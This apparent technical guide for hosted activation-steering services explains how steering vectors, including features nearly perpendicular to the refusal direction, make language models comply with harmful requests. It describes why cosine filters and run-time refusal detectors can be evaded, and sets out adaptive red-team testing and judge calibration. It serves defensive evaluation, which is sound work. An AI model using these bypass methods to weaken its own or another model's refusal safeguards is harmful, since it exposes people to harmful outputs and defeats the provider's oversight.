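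1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A provider that measures only the average rate will underestimate this risk. The provider can reduce the risk by counting refused requests per account and slowing down accounts that repeat a request under different steering. Korznikov and colleagues also found that vectors with narrow effects could be combined into one that worked on many more requests, so the provider should not assume the effects will stay narrow.

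### The test on Goodfire's service

Korznikov and colleagues also tried one of the strongest features at default settings on Goodfire's public service, which ran Llama 3.1 8B. The feature's label described an ordinary commercial concept. The paper shows harmful answers to five requests. These answers opened with a disclaimer or were presented as fiction or a hypothetical example.

This was a case study, and the team did not report a success rate, so it does not show how often the service failed. It does show that the problem occurred in a hosted service as well as in laboratory copies of the model. Goodfire had removed features associated with harmful content, but this feature's label gave no reason to remove it. A strict cap on the coefficient also helps little if the default value is already enough to cause the failure.

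Some of these replies open with a disclaimer, so a provider that counts every reply that starts that way as a refusal would have scored them as safe in testing.

### Why a cosine threshold passes these features

The 30 most harmful features are nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, so they do not appear to work by pointing partly against refusal. Korznikov and colleagues calculated the cosine between each of these features and the refusal direction, and found a mean of 0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.021.

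In this model's 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016 and an average absolute value of about 0.012. The 30 features are therefore slightly more aligned with the refusal direction than expected by chance. But the seven strongest, which worked on 25 to 35 prompts each, had cosines with an average absolute value of only 0.013, about the same as random vectors.

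A threshold of 0.10 lets all of this through, since it is more than three standard deviations above the mean cosine even for the 30 harmful features. Lowering it doesn't help, because a threshold of 0.027 would reject about 8% of random vectors and still accept many of the harmful features. The strongest feature had a cosine of 0.005, and a threshold low enough to catch it would reject about three-quarters of random vectors and presumably a similar share of customers' vectors.

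Li and colleagues found that cosine with the refusal direction predicted a steering vector's effect very well in five of six models. In those five, a cosine of 0.027 against refusal would predict only 1 to 5 extra percentage points of harmful compliance at their standard strength and under one jailbreak wording. The strongest features in the other study added 25 to 35 points on plain requests. The two results are compatible because cosine is informative when vectors differ a lot in how far they point against refusal, but something else must account for the differences among vectors that are all nearly perpendicular to it.

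Part of the effect may come from length alone. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors comparable in length to the model's own activations. Because later layers rescale the residual stream, a long vector makes everything else in it smaller by comparison. Suppose an activation has length 20 and a refusal component of 8, which is a cosine of 0.40. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 leaves the component at 8 but raises the total length to 28.3, and the cosine falls to 0.28. In general, a perpendicular vector that is ρ times as long as the activation multiplies the refusal signal that the next layer reads by

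1 / √(1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 0.25 the loss is 3%, and at ρ = 1 it is 29%. A projection filter cannot detect this loss, because the vector has no component along the refusal direction. Capping the vector's length limits the loss directly.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation. It weakens the model's representation of the request as much as its tendency to refuse. It would also affect all prompts in the same way, but different features worked on different prompts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere with nonlinear computations in later layers, though they did not identify which computations.

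### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors with one effect

An informal experiment published in 2024 suggests how many unknown directions there could be. It started from a steering vector that made Qwen 1.5 1.8B Chat, a small model with 2,048 dimensions, reply in code. The experimenter then searched for a second vector that was perpendicular to the first but had the same effect on later layers, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Roughly 800 of these vectors made the model write code. A search that started from a vector for suppressing refusal also found many substitutes.

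One might suppose that all 800 vectors contain a little of one true "code" direction. Geometry limits how much they can contain. Let d be a direction of length 1, and let u₁, u₂, …, u_k be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The components of d along these vectors are their cosines with d, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the components cannot add up to more than the squared length of d:

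(u₁ · d)² + (u₂ · d)² + … + (u_k · d)² ≤ 1

If every cosine equals δ, the left side is kδ², so

k ≤ 1/δ²

At most 11 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.30 with the same direction, and at most 100 can each have a cosine of 0.10. If 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with a direction, that cosine can be at most about 0.035. Two random vectors in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.022, so the 800 could be only slightly more aligned with a shared direction than random vectors are.

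The same bound limits what a cosine threshold can block. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, at most 100 of any 4,096 perpendicular directions can reach a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction, so a filter with that threshold must accept at least 3,996. Most of those probably don't affect refusal, but the filter cannot distinguish them from any that do.

Blocking the substitutes individually would also weaken customers' steering vectors. Removing 800 of 2,048 dimensions takes away 39% of a random vector's squared length, which leaves 78% of its length. Many customers' vectors would lose more, because useful directions are not spread evenly across the dimensions.

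Capping vector length is more promising. The original vector had a length of 7, while the substitutes needed lengths well above that, up to about 20. When the experimenter scaled some of them back to 7, the model refused a harmful test prompt as it normally would. A cap slightly above 7 would have allowed the original vector and stopped those substitutes. However, the search did not penalise length, so it may have missed shorter substitutes that work.

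A single shared direction is still an unlikely explanation, even though the 800 other vectors are longer than the original. Suppose the original vector had a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction. At length 7, it would push activations 3.5 along that direction. The bound then limits the other 800 to an average cosine of at most about 0.03, which gives a push of 0.6 at length 20. A push one-sixth as large should not have the same effect. More likely, later layers turn very different edits into similar activations. Someone who reran the code found this eight layers after the edit, where different code vectors produced activations pointing in nearly the same direction and random vectors did not. This is unsurprising because the search had rewarded such a match, but it shows that perpendicular edits can lead to similar activations.

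### Setting this against the evidence for a threshold

These results seem to contradict the test in which Aidakhmetov and colleagues limited a tampered vector's cosine to 0.10 and the attacker regained only 3% of the lost effect. The experiments differ in vector length and in the goal of each search.

| Experiment | Search target | Vector length | Result with a low cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered vectors | High cosine with the known refusal-suppressing direction | A modest multiple of an ordinary steering vector | Almost no added harm |
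| Random vectors and features | None | Comparable to the activation | Some harm from most features |
| Perpendicular vectors | Same effect as an existing vector | Up to about three times the original | Same effect, lost at the original length |

The tampering search optimized only for a high cosine, so limiting the cosine left the attacker with little more than an ordinary steering vector.

The figures are also more consistent than they seem. Harmful compliance was 4.3% with the untampered vector and 5.7% with the tampered vector with the limit applied, both within the range produced by random steering. The limit removed the harm the attacker had added, but not any harm caused by steering itself.

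A provider could measure how much protection a threshold gives by running two searches for steering vectors, one rewarded for cosine with the blocked subspace and the other for harmful compliance. Both would use the same model, prompts and judge, and the provider would repeat them at several vector lengths up to its cap. Every vector would have a cosine of at most 0.10 with the blocked subspace. The provider would also test random vectors of the same lengths to measure how much harm comes from steering in general. The final test should use new prompts, since a vector tuned on a few requests may work only on those.

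The possible results would lead to different decisions:

- If the compliance search does no better than random vectors at any permitted length, the threshold catches the directions that matter, and only a lower cap will reduce the remaining harm.
- If it beats random vectors only when the vectors are long, the cap is doing most of the work, and the provider should tighten it before adding more blocked directions.
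- If it succeeds with short vectors, neither restriction is enough, and the provider needs a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the direction.

The last result is quite possible, because Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by their effect and found some that control refusal but are nearly independent of the usual one. They did not test those directions under the limits of a hosted service. Until someone does, a provider should treat the threshold as protection against known directions only, and set the cap as though unknown ones exist.

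### Measuring refusal in later layers

If different edits converge later in the model, the provider could measure a vector's effect on refusal several layers after the vector is added, rather than checking its direction when it enters.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, give the best reason to expect this to work. They treated the layers after the steering point as a network of connections and estimated how much of the steering effect each connection carried. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, a subset of 8% to 11% of the connections, called a circuit, was enough to recover 85% of the effect.

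They then compared three refusal vectors for each of the two smaller models, one computed as a difference in means and two trained by different methods. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. A filter based on a cosine threshold could therefore treat these vectors as quite different, although the model processes them in nearly the same way.

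The study also indicates that a monitor would miss most of steering's effect on refusal if it measured only which tokens attention heads read, and not what they copy from those tokens. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Steering lost only 9% of its effect on average when Cheng and colleagues held the choice of tokens at its unsteered value, but 64% when they did the same with the copied content.

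A simple version of the check uses the same comparison of steered and unsteered runs as the audit of edits spread over several layers. Let r̂ be the refusal direction at a chosen later layer, and let x and x′ be the activations there without and with the edit, at the last token before the reply. The provider calculates

fall = (r̂ · x) / ‖x‖ − (r̂ · x′) / ‖x′‖

and rejects the edit if the fall is too large. Dividing by the lengths matters. In the earlier example, a long perpendicular vector left the refusal component at 8, so a check on the component alone would find no change. The formula gives 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12.

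The provider could run this check once for each new vector, on a fixed panel of harmful prompts, or on every request. A panel takes less compute but misses vectors that work only on prompts outside it, and most of the features in the study by Korznikov and colleagues worked only on some prompts. A check on every request tests the vector on the prompt the user sends. It requires a second pass over the prompt but not a second reply.

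Cheng and colleagues studied how steering works and did not test a monitor. All their vectors came from examples of refusal, so the provider may learn little from the circuit those vectors share about a random vector that disrupts refusal some other way. Cui and colleagues removed refusals while leaving a set of refusal features nearly unchanged, which suggests that an adaptive user could also keep a measurement at a later layer steady. Measuring several refusal directions at several layers would make this harder.

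Another option is to measure a vector's effect on the model's output. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measures how far steering changes the probabilities of words that indicate a refusal, and ignores changes to other words so as not to penalise the behaviour the vector is meant to produce. Its safety score gets worse when steering makes refusal less likely, and can improve beyond the unsteered level when it makes refusal more likely. A provider could apply the same measure to uploaded vectors. It needs no refusal direction, so it can detect harm from a direction that nobody has identified, but it will miss cases in which the model starts to refuse and then complies.

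An even simpler option is for the provider to run the prompt through the unsteered model first and apply the user's edit only if that model is not about to refuse. The user's vector cannot affect this decision, whichever way it points. In principle, this would stop every steering vector from making the model comply with undisguised requests that the unsteered model recognises as harmful.

With this check, customers could no longer use steering to reduce unnecessary refusals, because the unsteered model's mistakes would be final. The check would also miss jailbreak prompts that get past the unsteered model, and Li and colleagues found that steering and jailbreak wording are more effective together than either is alone. It is also weaker in long conversations, because earlier steered replies become part of the prompt, and the unsteered model may continue an answer it would never have started.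 A provider can repeat the check during the reply, but this takes more compute.

### Restoring refusal while the model runs

Another defence leaves the user's vector alone and adds refusal back when the prompt looks harmful. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, developed a method of this kind to defend against jailbreak prompts. Adding a refusal vector to every activation would make the model refuse harmless requests too, so their method calculates a different correction for each activation h:

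h → h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix that turns an activation into a correction. Sheng and colleagues chose Δ to satisfy two conditions:

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts

Δh ≈ r for harmful prompts

where r is the refusal vector. To meet the first, they collected activations from many harmless prompts and found the directions in which those activations have almost no component. These directions span what mathematicians call the null space. They restricted Δ to reading only that space, so it has almost nothing to work with on a harmless prompt. To meet the second, they used a form of linear regression to find the matrix that best turns harmful activations into r.

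Every harmful prompt has the same target, r, so the solution takes a simple form:

Δh = (w · h) r

The vector w acts as a detector. Its dot product with the activation is close to 0 on harmless prompts and close to 1 on harmful ones, and this value sets how much of the refusal vector is added. In two dimensions, suppose harmless activations always have a second entry of 0, such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one is (3, 2). With w = (0, 0.5), the dot product is 0 for the first two and 1 for the third, so the full refusal vector is added only to the third.

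This design assumes that the attacker controls only the text. On a steering service, the user also changes h. If the user adds a vector v before the correction, the detector reads

w · (h + v) = w · h + w · v

and a negative w · v weakens the correction. In the example, adding (0, −2) to the harmful activation gives (3, 0), which the detector treats as harmless. The opposite problem affects ordinary customers. If a vector for a formal tone happens to have a positive w · v, the service will push the model towards refusing harmless requests.

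The provider can avoid both problems by reading w · h from a run without the user's edit. Alternatively, it can add w to the blocked subspace, so that cleaning makes w · v equal to zero. This second method protects the detector only at the layer where the user adds the vector, so a run without the edit is the better choice for a provider that applies the correction at several layers.

Even a correct detector doesn't guarantee a refusal. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the most harmful features had almost no component against the refusal direction, so adding r would not restore anything they had removed. It might still outweigh their effect, since a strong enough refusal vector makes a model refuse almost anything. The provider would have to measure this with steered prompts.

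In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of AlphaSteer and three similar methods. For each model, they started with 50 prompts that it had answered harmfully. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half the neighbours copied the structure of the harmful request, and the other half reused its alarming words in an innocent context. A good repair should make the model refuse the harmful versions and still answer the harmless ones.

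These are the results for AlphaSteer, with the unsteered figure first:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | 66% → 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 73% | 99% → 96% | 62% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% → 88% | 97% → 74% | 68% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% → 66% | 99% → 95% | 58% → 48% |

The unsteered refusal rates are low because the team chose prompts that each model had already failed to refuse. AlphaSteer greatly raised refusal rates on every model. It was also far more selective than adding the refusal direction to every prompt, which caused the models to answer only 28% to 67% of the harmless neighbours.

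The side effects are still larger than the original paper suggests. Sheng and colleagues report that the method improves safety without compromising general capabilities, but Canesse and colleagues found that it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Llama also stopped answering almost a quarter of the harmless neighbours, mostly those that shared the structure of a harmful request. The correction can vanish only on activations similar to the harmless ones used to build it, and the neighbours' activations may have been too different. Canesse and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to their settings, so better tuning might reduce the losses.

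A general test can miss this kind of damage. Another method in the comparison adds the refusal direction only when a prompt meets a condition. It lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 0.1 points, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Llama answered fell by 26 points. A provider should therefore include such requests when it tests any run-time defence. If it offers steering, it should also repeat the test with common customer vectors switched on, because these vectors move harmless activations away from the ones used to fit the matrix.

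### Training the model to withstand internal edits

A company that trains its own model can try to make refusal harder to disturb. Korznikov and colleagues suggest adversarial training, in which the company makes the attack part of the training. For internal edits, each step would first look for a change to the activations that makes the model answer a harmful prompt, then adjust the model so that it refuses despite the change. In symbols, the company chooses the model's parameters to minimise

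(largest loss on harmful prompts over all edits e with ‖e‖ ≤ L) + (loss on harmless prompts under ordinary steering)

The loss is high when the model answers a harmful prompt or handles a harmless one badly. Setting L to the service's length cap trains the model against edits that users could submit. Without the term for harmless prompts, the model might learn to ignore steering altogether, or to refuse whenever anyone steers it.

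Searching at every training step for the edit that most weakens safety takes a lot of compute. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the refusal direction was close to the worst possible edit for safety. If that holds for a provider's model, the provider could use less compute by training against this edit instead of searching. It would have to recheck that the edit was still close to the worst as training progressed, because a model trained to withstand one edit may become most vulnerable to another.

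The paper itself links the shape of refusal inside a model to the way the model learned to refuse. Training with varied opening phrases for refusals can raise what mathematicians call the stable rank and weaken attacks that remove the refusal direction. Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the strengths of the set along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest, then

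stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Squared strengths of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 10, and dividing by the largest gives 10/9, or about 1.1. Removing the strongest direction takes away 90% of that total. Squared strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give 10/4 = 2.5, and removing the strongest direction takes away 40%.

Training a model to refuse in more varied ways would take little work, because the provider only has to rewrite some of the training examples. But it makes a projection filter harder to build. A single check can block most steering against refusal if the model refuses along one main direction, but if refusal is spread over many directions, the provider has to find and block them all. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the interface. A service that only lets users choose from a menu and has a good filter may gain little. A service that lets users run their own code inside the model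 could gain more, because a filter on vectors doesn't apply there.

Resisting the removal of one direction is different from resisting random edits. Spreading refusal out might help with both, since an edit that disrupts one part would leave others working, but it could also leave each part weak enough for a random vector to disrupt. Before relaxing any other restriction because of this training, a provider should measure harmful compliance when the model is steered with random vectors and ordinary features, as well as when the refusal direction is removed.

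## Testing the restrictions before release

Most of the evidence for these restrictions comes from geometry and from studies of other models, so the provider needs to measure how they work on its own model and interface before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. For a steering service, the requirement might be that a user who knows the dictionary and the rules cannot raise compliance with harmful requests more than two percentage points above the unsteered rate. Writing this down before testing keeps the provider from later choosing a threshold to fit its results.

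### The conditions to compare

The provider runs the same harmful prompts without steering, then with unrestricted steering, and then with each restriction added in turn. In the same runs it measures benign steering, over-refusal and accuracy on a general test such as MMLU. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Condition | Harmful compliance | Benign steering works | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
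| No steering | 2% | – | 6% | 68% |
| Steering, no restrictions | 32% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Blocklist added | 26% | 79% | 5% | 64% |
| Length cap added | 12% | 66% | 6% | 67% |
| Projection filter added | 8% | 64% | 9% | 67% |

The unsteered rate separates the harm steering causes from failures the model already had. The second row shows how much harm there is to prevent. If it were only 3%, the test vectors would be too weak to show whether the restrictions work. Together the restrictions remove

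(32 − 8) / (32 − 2) = 80%

of the added harm, but the service still fails the requirement, because 8% is six points above the unsteered rate.

The table also shows how much each restriction reduces benign steering. The cap prevents the most harm but also causes most of this loss. These figures depend on the order in which the restrictions were added, since a later one can only block what the earlier ones let through. The provider should therefore also test the full set with each restriction removed in turn. If harmful compliance stays at 8% without the blocklist, the other two restrictions already prevent the harm that the blocklist would prevent.

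The tester should choose new vectors and strengths for each row, because a user whose vector is rejected will try another. Some prompts should include jailbreak wording, because steering and jailbreaks are often more effective together.

### Measuring side effects

A test of general ability can miss large changes in safety. At the steering strength Korznikov and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%, but steering with most features made the model answer at least one harmful prompt.

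Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* when they added vectors during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. Raising the strength of a hallucination vector on Qwen 2.5 7B cut compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while MMLU accuracy stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%. An increase in harmful compliance could just as easily leave MMLU accuracy unchanged.

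Testing on only one set of harmful prompts can also mislead. When Tang and colleagues applied a sycophancy vector to Qwen 2.5 14B, the overall HarmBench score did not change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested safety interventions that act while the model runs, and several raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. They had little effect on general knowledge or mathematics, but some lowered scores on coding and tool use. A provider whose customers build coding assistants should test coding and tool use directly.

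The broadest set of measures comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, who tested five steering methods on 17 datasets. They summarise the unintended changes in one number, called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the tests that steering was not meant to affect)

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of five tests changes by 10 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is about 4.5. If all five change by 2 points, entanglement is 2, although the average change is the same. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so the provider should also look at the result of each test.

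Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average, while social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed most. Siu and colleagues normally excluded steering directions that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. A provider could use the same check as a first screen because it takes little compute, but it would miss a vector that changes only the replies to harmful prompts.

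### Results that look like success

Strong steering can lower harmful compliance just by making replies incoherent. Tang and colleagues checked some of their judges' labels by hand to separate incoherent replies from harmful answers.

The rate can also fall because the model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues measure how selective a model is by the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. If a restriction raises refusals of harmful prompts from 70% to 95% and refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 40%, the gap shrinks from 65 points to 55, so the model has become less selective even though it refuses more harmful prompts.

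A filter will also seem to work if the provider tests it only with the refusal direction used to build it. Cleaning gives every vector a cosine of exactly zero with that direction, so the filter passes this test regardless of what other vectors do. The provider should find test directions using prompt sets and search methods that it did not use to build the filter. It should also test the filter on random vectors, ordinary features and the kinds of vectors its customers use.

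Test results may also fail to hold in the real service if it differs from the test setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat did not carry over to agents, which work through tasks in many steps. A cap on steering strength that is safe in chat may be too loose or needlessly tight for an agent.

### Specifying an adaptive test

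Tests with a fixed list of attacks have often overstated how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on Qwen3 4B. The highest success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

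These studies attacked models through text. Nasr and colleagues found that automated searches over text were slow and unreliable, partly because words can change only in discrete steps. A steering vector can change by any small amount, which should make automated search easier. The results for text may therefore understate the risk to a service that accepts any vector.

An adaptive test is informative only if the provider specifies what the tester can know and do:

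| What to specify | Weak test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tester is unaware of the restrictions | Tester has the dictionary, rules and thresholds, and the weights if they are public |
| Feedback | None | Replies and rejection messages, as a user would see them |
| Number of queries | A few dozen | As many as a patient user could send |
| Permitted edits | One feature at a fixed strength | Every sum, strength and layer the service allows |
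| Goal | High cosine with the blocked direction | Harmful compliance |
| Final scoring | Prompts used in the search | Those prompts and new ones |

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of such a specification. The attacker could change certain web pages but not the agent or its defence, could see the agent's responses or the defence's explanations, and had up to 10 rounds of queries. A separate test reused attacks developed against another agent, without querying the target. The equivalent test for steering would develop vectors on a public copy of the model and then submit them to the hosted service.

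Ten rounds would be far too few for a steering service. At Neuronpedia's limit of 240 steering requests an hour, one account could send 172,800 in 30 days, so a test with 1,000 queries covers only about four hours of use at that rate. The provider should run at least one test with full access to the model and a large computing budget, and another with only a user's access. If only the first test gets past the restrictions, they depend on users lacking the necessary knowledge or computing power.

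The result of a test can depend on what the tester optimizes for. Testers can calculate cosine similarity as a stand-in for compliance without generating any replies, but a search for high similarity, like the one Aidakhmetov and colleagues ran against a threshold, can miss vectors that weaken refusal in another way. The tester can guide the search with a faster measure, such as the probability that the model begins a refusal, as long as the final score is based on complete replies.

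Human testers are also useful. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on every case in a selected set, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People are probably most useful for testing a menu, because they can reason about its labels but few could improvise a list of 4,096 numbers.

Even a strong test that finds no way around the restrictions shows only that that particular search failed. The provider can learn more by recording how much effort each successful bypass took. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use such estimates to predict how far safeguards would deter real misuse, and set release thresholds based on those predictions.

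### How many trials are enough

If a model with the restrictions in place gives no harmful answers in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For larger tests, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Ten rewordings of one request, or ten replies to the same prompt, are not ten independent trials. The rule also does not apply to an adaptive search, in which each attempt depends on earlier ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter prevented every leak of secret information in 15,000 adaptive attacks. The rule would put the failure rate below 0.02%, but a different attacker might succeed much more often.

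Comparing two conditions takes more data than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful compliance from 5% to 2%, the provider needs about 580 prompts per condition if it samples them separately. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually requires fewer, because only prompts whose outcomes differ between conditions affect the comparison. If a filter turns eight harmful answers into safe ones and one safe answer into a harmful one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

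Searching for the worst setting also tends to overstate its failure rate. Suppose 20 settings all have a true failure rate of 2%, and the provider tests each on a separate sample of 100 prompts. There is about a 65% chance that at least one will show a rate of 5% or more. The provider should retest the worst settings on new prompts before reporting their rates.

Testing each feature in a dictionary of 65,536 on 100 prompts, at one strength and in one direction, takes about 6.6 million replies. At 100 replies a second, that is about 18 hours, which is practical for a large company. Testing every combination of features is impractical, because the dictionary has about 2.1 billion pairs alone, and testing those on 100 prompts each would take about 68 years at the same speed.

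Screening in two stages takes less computation. Testing every feature on 20 prompts requires 1.3 million replies and catches nearly every feature that works on 35% of harmful prompts. This test misses about 36% of the features that work on only 5% of harmful prompts, so the provider should also run longer tests on a random sample of the features that passed.

### Checking the judge

Few providers can have people read millions of replies, so another model usually decides which ones are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of replies a judge calls harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies it catches. The last column follows from Gao's figures:

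| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The true rate was about 45%, based on the human labels. A provider using the weakest judge would have concluded that the model was nearly safe. The three general chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model could do much better.

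The table also shows why measuring the judge's precision alone is not enough. Korznikov and colleagues had people check only the replies that their judge had labeled harmful, so their rates could be too low if the judge missed many harmful replies.

A provider can correct for both kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that amounts to

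true rate ≈ (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of safe replies that the judge calls harmful. For the HarmBench classifier this was about 16% in Gao's data, so the formula gives (0.53 − 0.16) / (0.97 − 0.16), or roughly 45%.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the classifier's precision. This works only if the provider measures precision on replies that are harmful about as often as the ones being tested. Suppose only 2% of a restricted service's replies are harmful. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the HarmBench classifier would report about 18%. Multiplying that by its original precision of 84% gives 15%, still far above the true 2%.

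The fuller formula is also unreliable at low rates of harm, because a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can be larger than the rate of harm itself. With 100 human-labelled safe replies, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that corrections become unstable with small labelled samples. When harm is rare, people should instead read every reply the judge flags, about 180 out of 1,000 in this example, and check a random sample of the rest for missed harm.

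The labelled replies should come from the steered model, since a judge that is accurate on ordinary text may be inaccurate on the output of an attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies to ordinary and adversarial prompts. On a balanced subset, the judges they tested were on average only slightly better than chance. The team labelled only replies that another judge had already classified as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals and made the task unusually hard. The results are a good reason to check a judge, but they probably overstate how often judges fail in ordinary testing.

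Using several judges does not replace human labels, because judges can make the same mistakes. The three judges in the study by Aidakhmetov and colleagues all agreed on 96% of replies to harmful prompts, but Schwinn and colleagues found sets of requests on which judges agreed almost completely and were still wrong.

The judge's errors also affect feature screening. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a harmless feature tested on 100 prompts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A provider that removed every flagged feature would lose most of its dictionary to false alarms.

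### Matching restrictions to the interface

How much the provider can test before launch depends on what it lets users do:

| Interface | Restrictions it needs | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Short approved menu | Tests of every feature and permitted combination, with fixed limits on strength | Harmful requests and jailbreak wordings outside the test set |
| Large menu with sums | Blocklist, cap on the total edit, projection filter on the sum, and an audit of the largest reachable push | Untested combinations that weaken refusal without using a known direction |
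| Arbitrary vectors | Strict length cap, cleaning at every layer where users can steer, and a check on refusal in later layers or an unsteered run | Any permitted vector that weakens refusal and escapes the later check |

Only the short menu allows near-complete testing. A menu of 50 features has 1,225 pairs, so testing every pair on 300 prompts at one combination of strengths requires 367,500 replies. This takes about an hour at 100 replies a second. A provider could offer this menu to all customers and limit the wider interfaces to approved researchers.

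Text classifiers on prompts and replies can catch harmful content whichever steering direction the user chose. However, Nasr and colleagues bypassed each of the four prompt-injection detectors they tested in at least 71% of cases. Account monitoring can reveal a user who keeps trying variations of a refused request, even when no single attempt looks suspicious.

### When to retest

Each new version of the model requires a full retest, because training can change the refusal directions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) links the parts of a model that produce refusal to the method used in its later training, so an update can affect the filter even if the model's size and design stay the same.

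The provider should also retest after it retrains the autoencoder, changes a cap or threshold, adds a steering layer, or offers steering in a new setting such as an agent. If it replaces the judge, it should rescore some old replies with the new one, because a change in the judge could otherwise look like a change in safety.

Attacks can improve even when the service stays the same. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment after release and suggests continuous testing or rewards for people who report jailbreaks. A steering provider could run a small fixed test every day to catch accidental changes and repeat the adaptive test on a schedule. It should decide in advance which results would lead it to tighten the cap or suspend steering.
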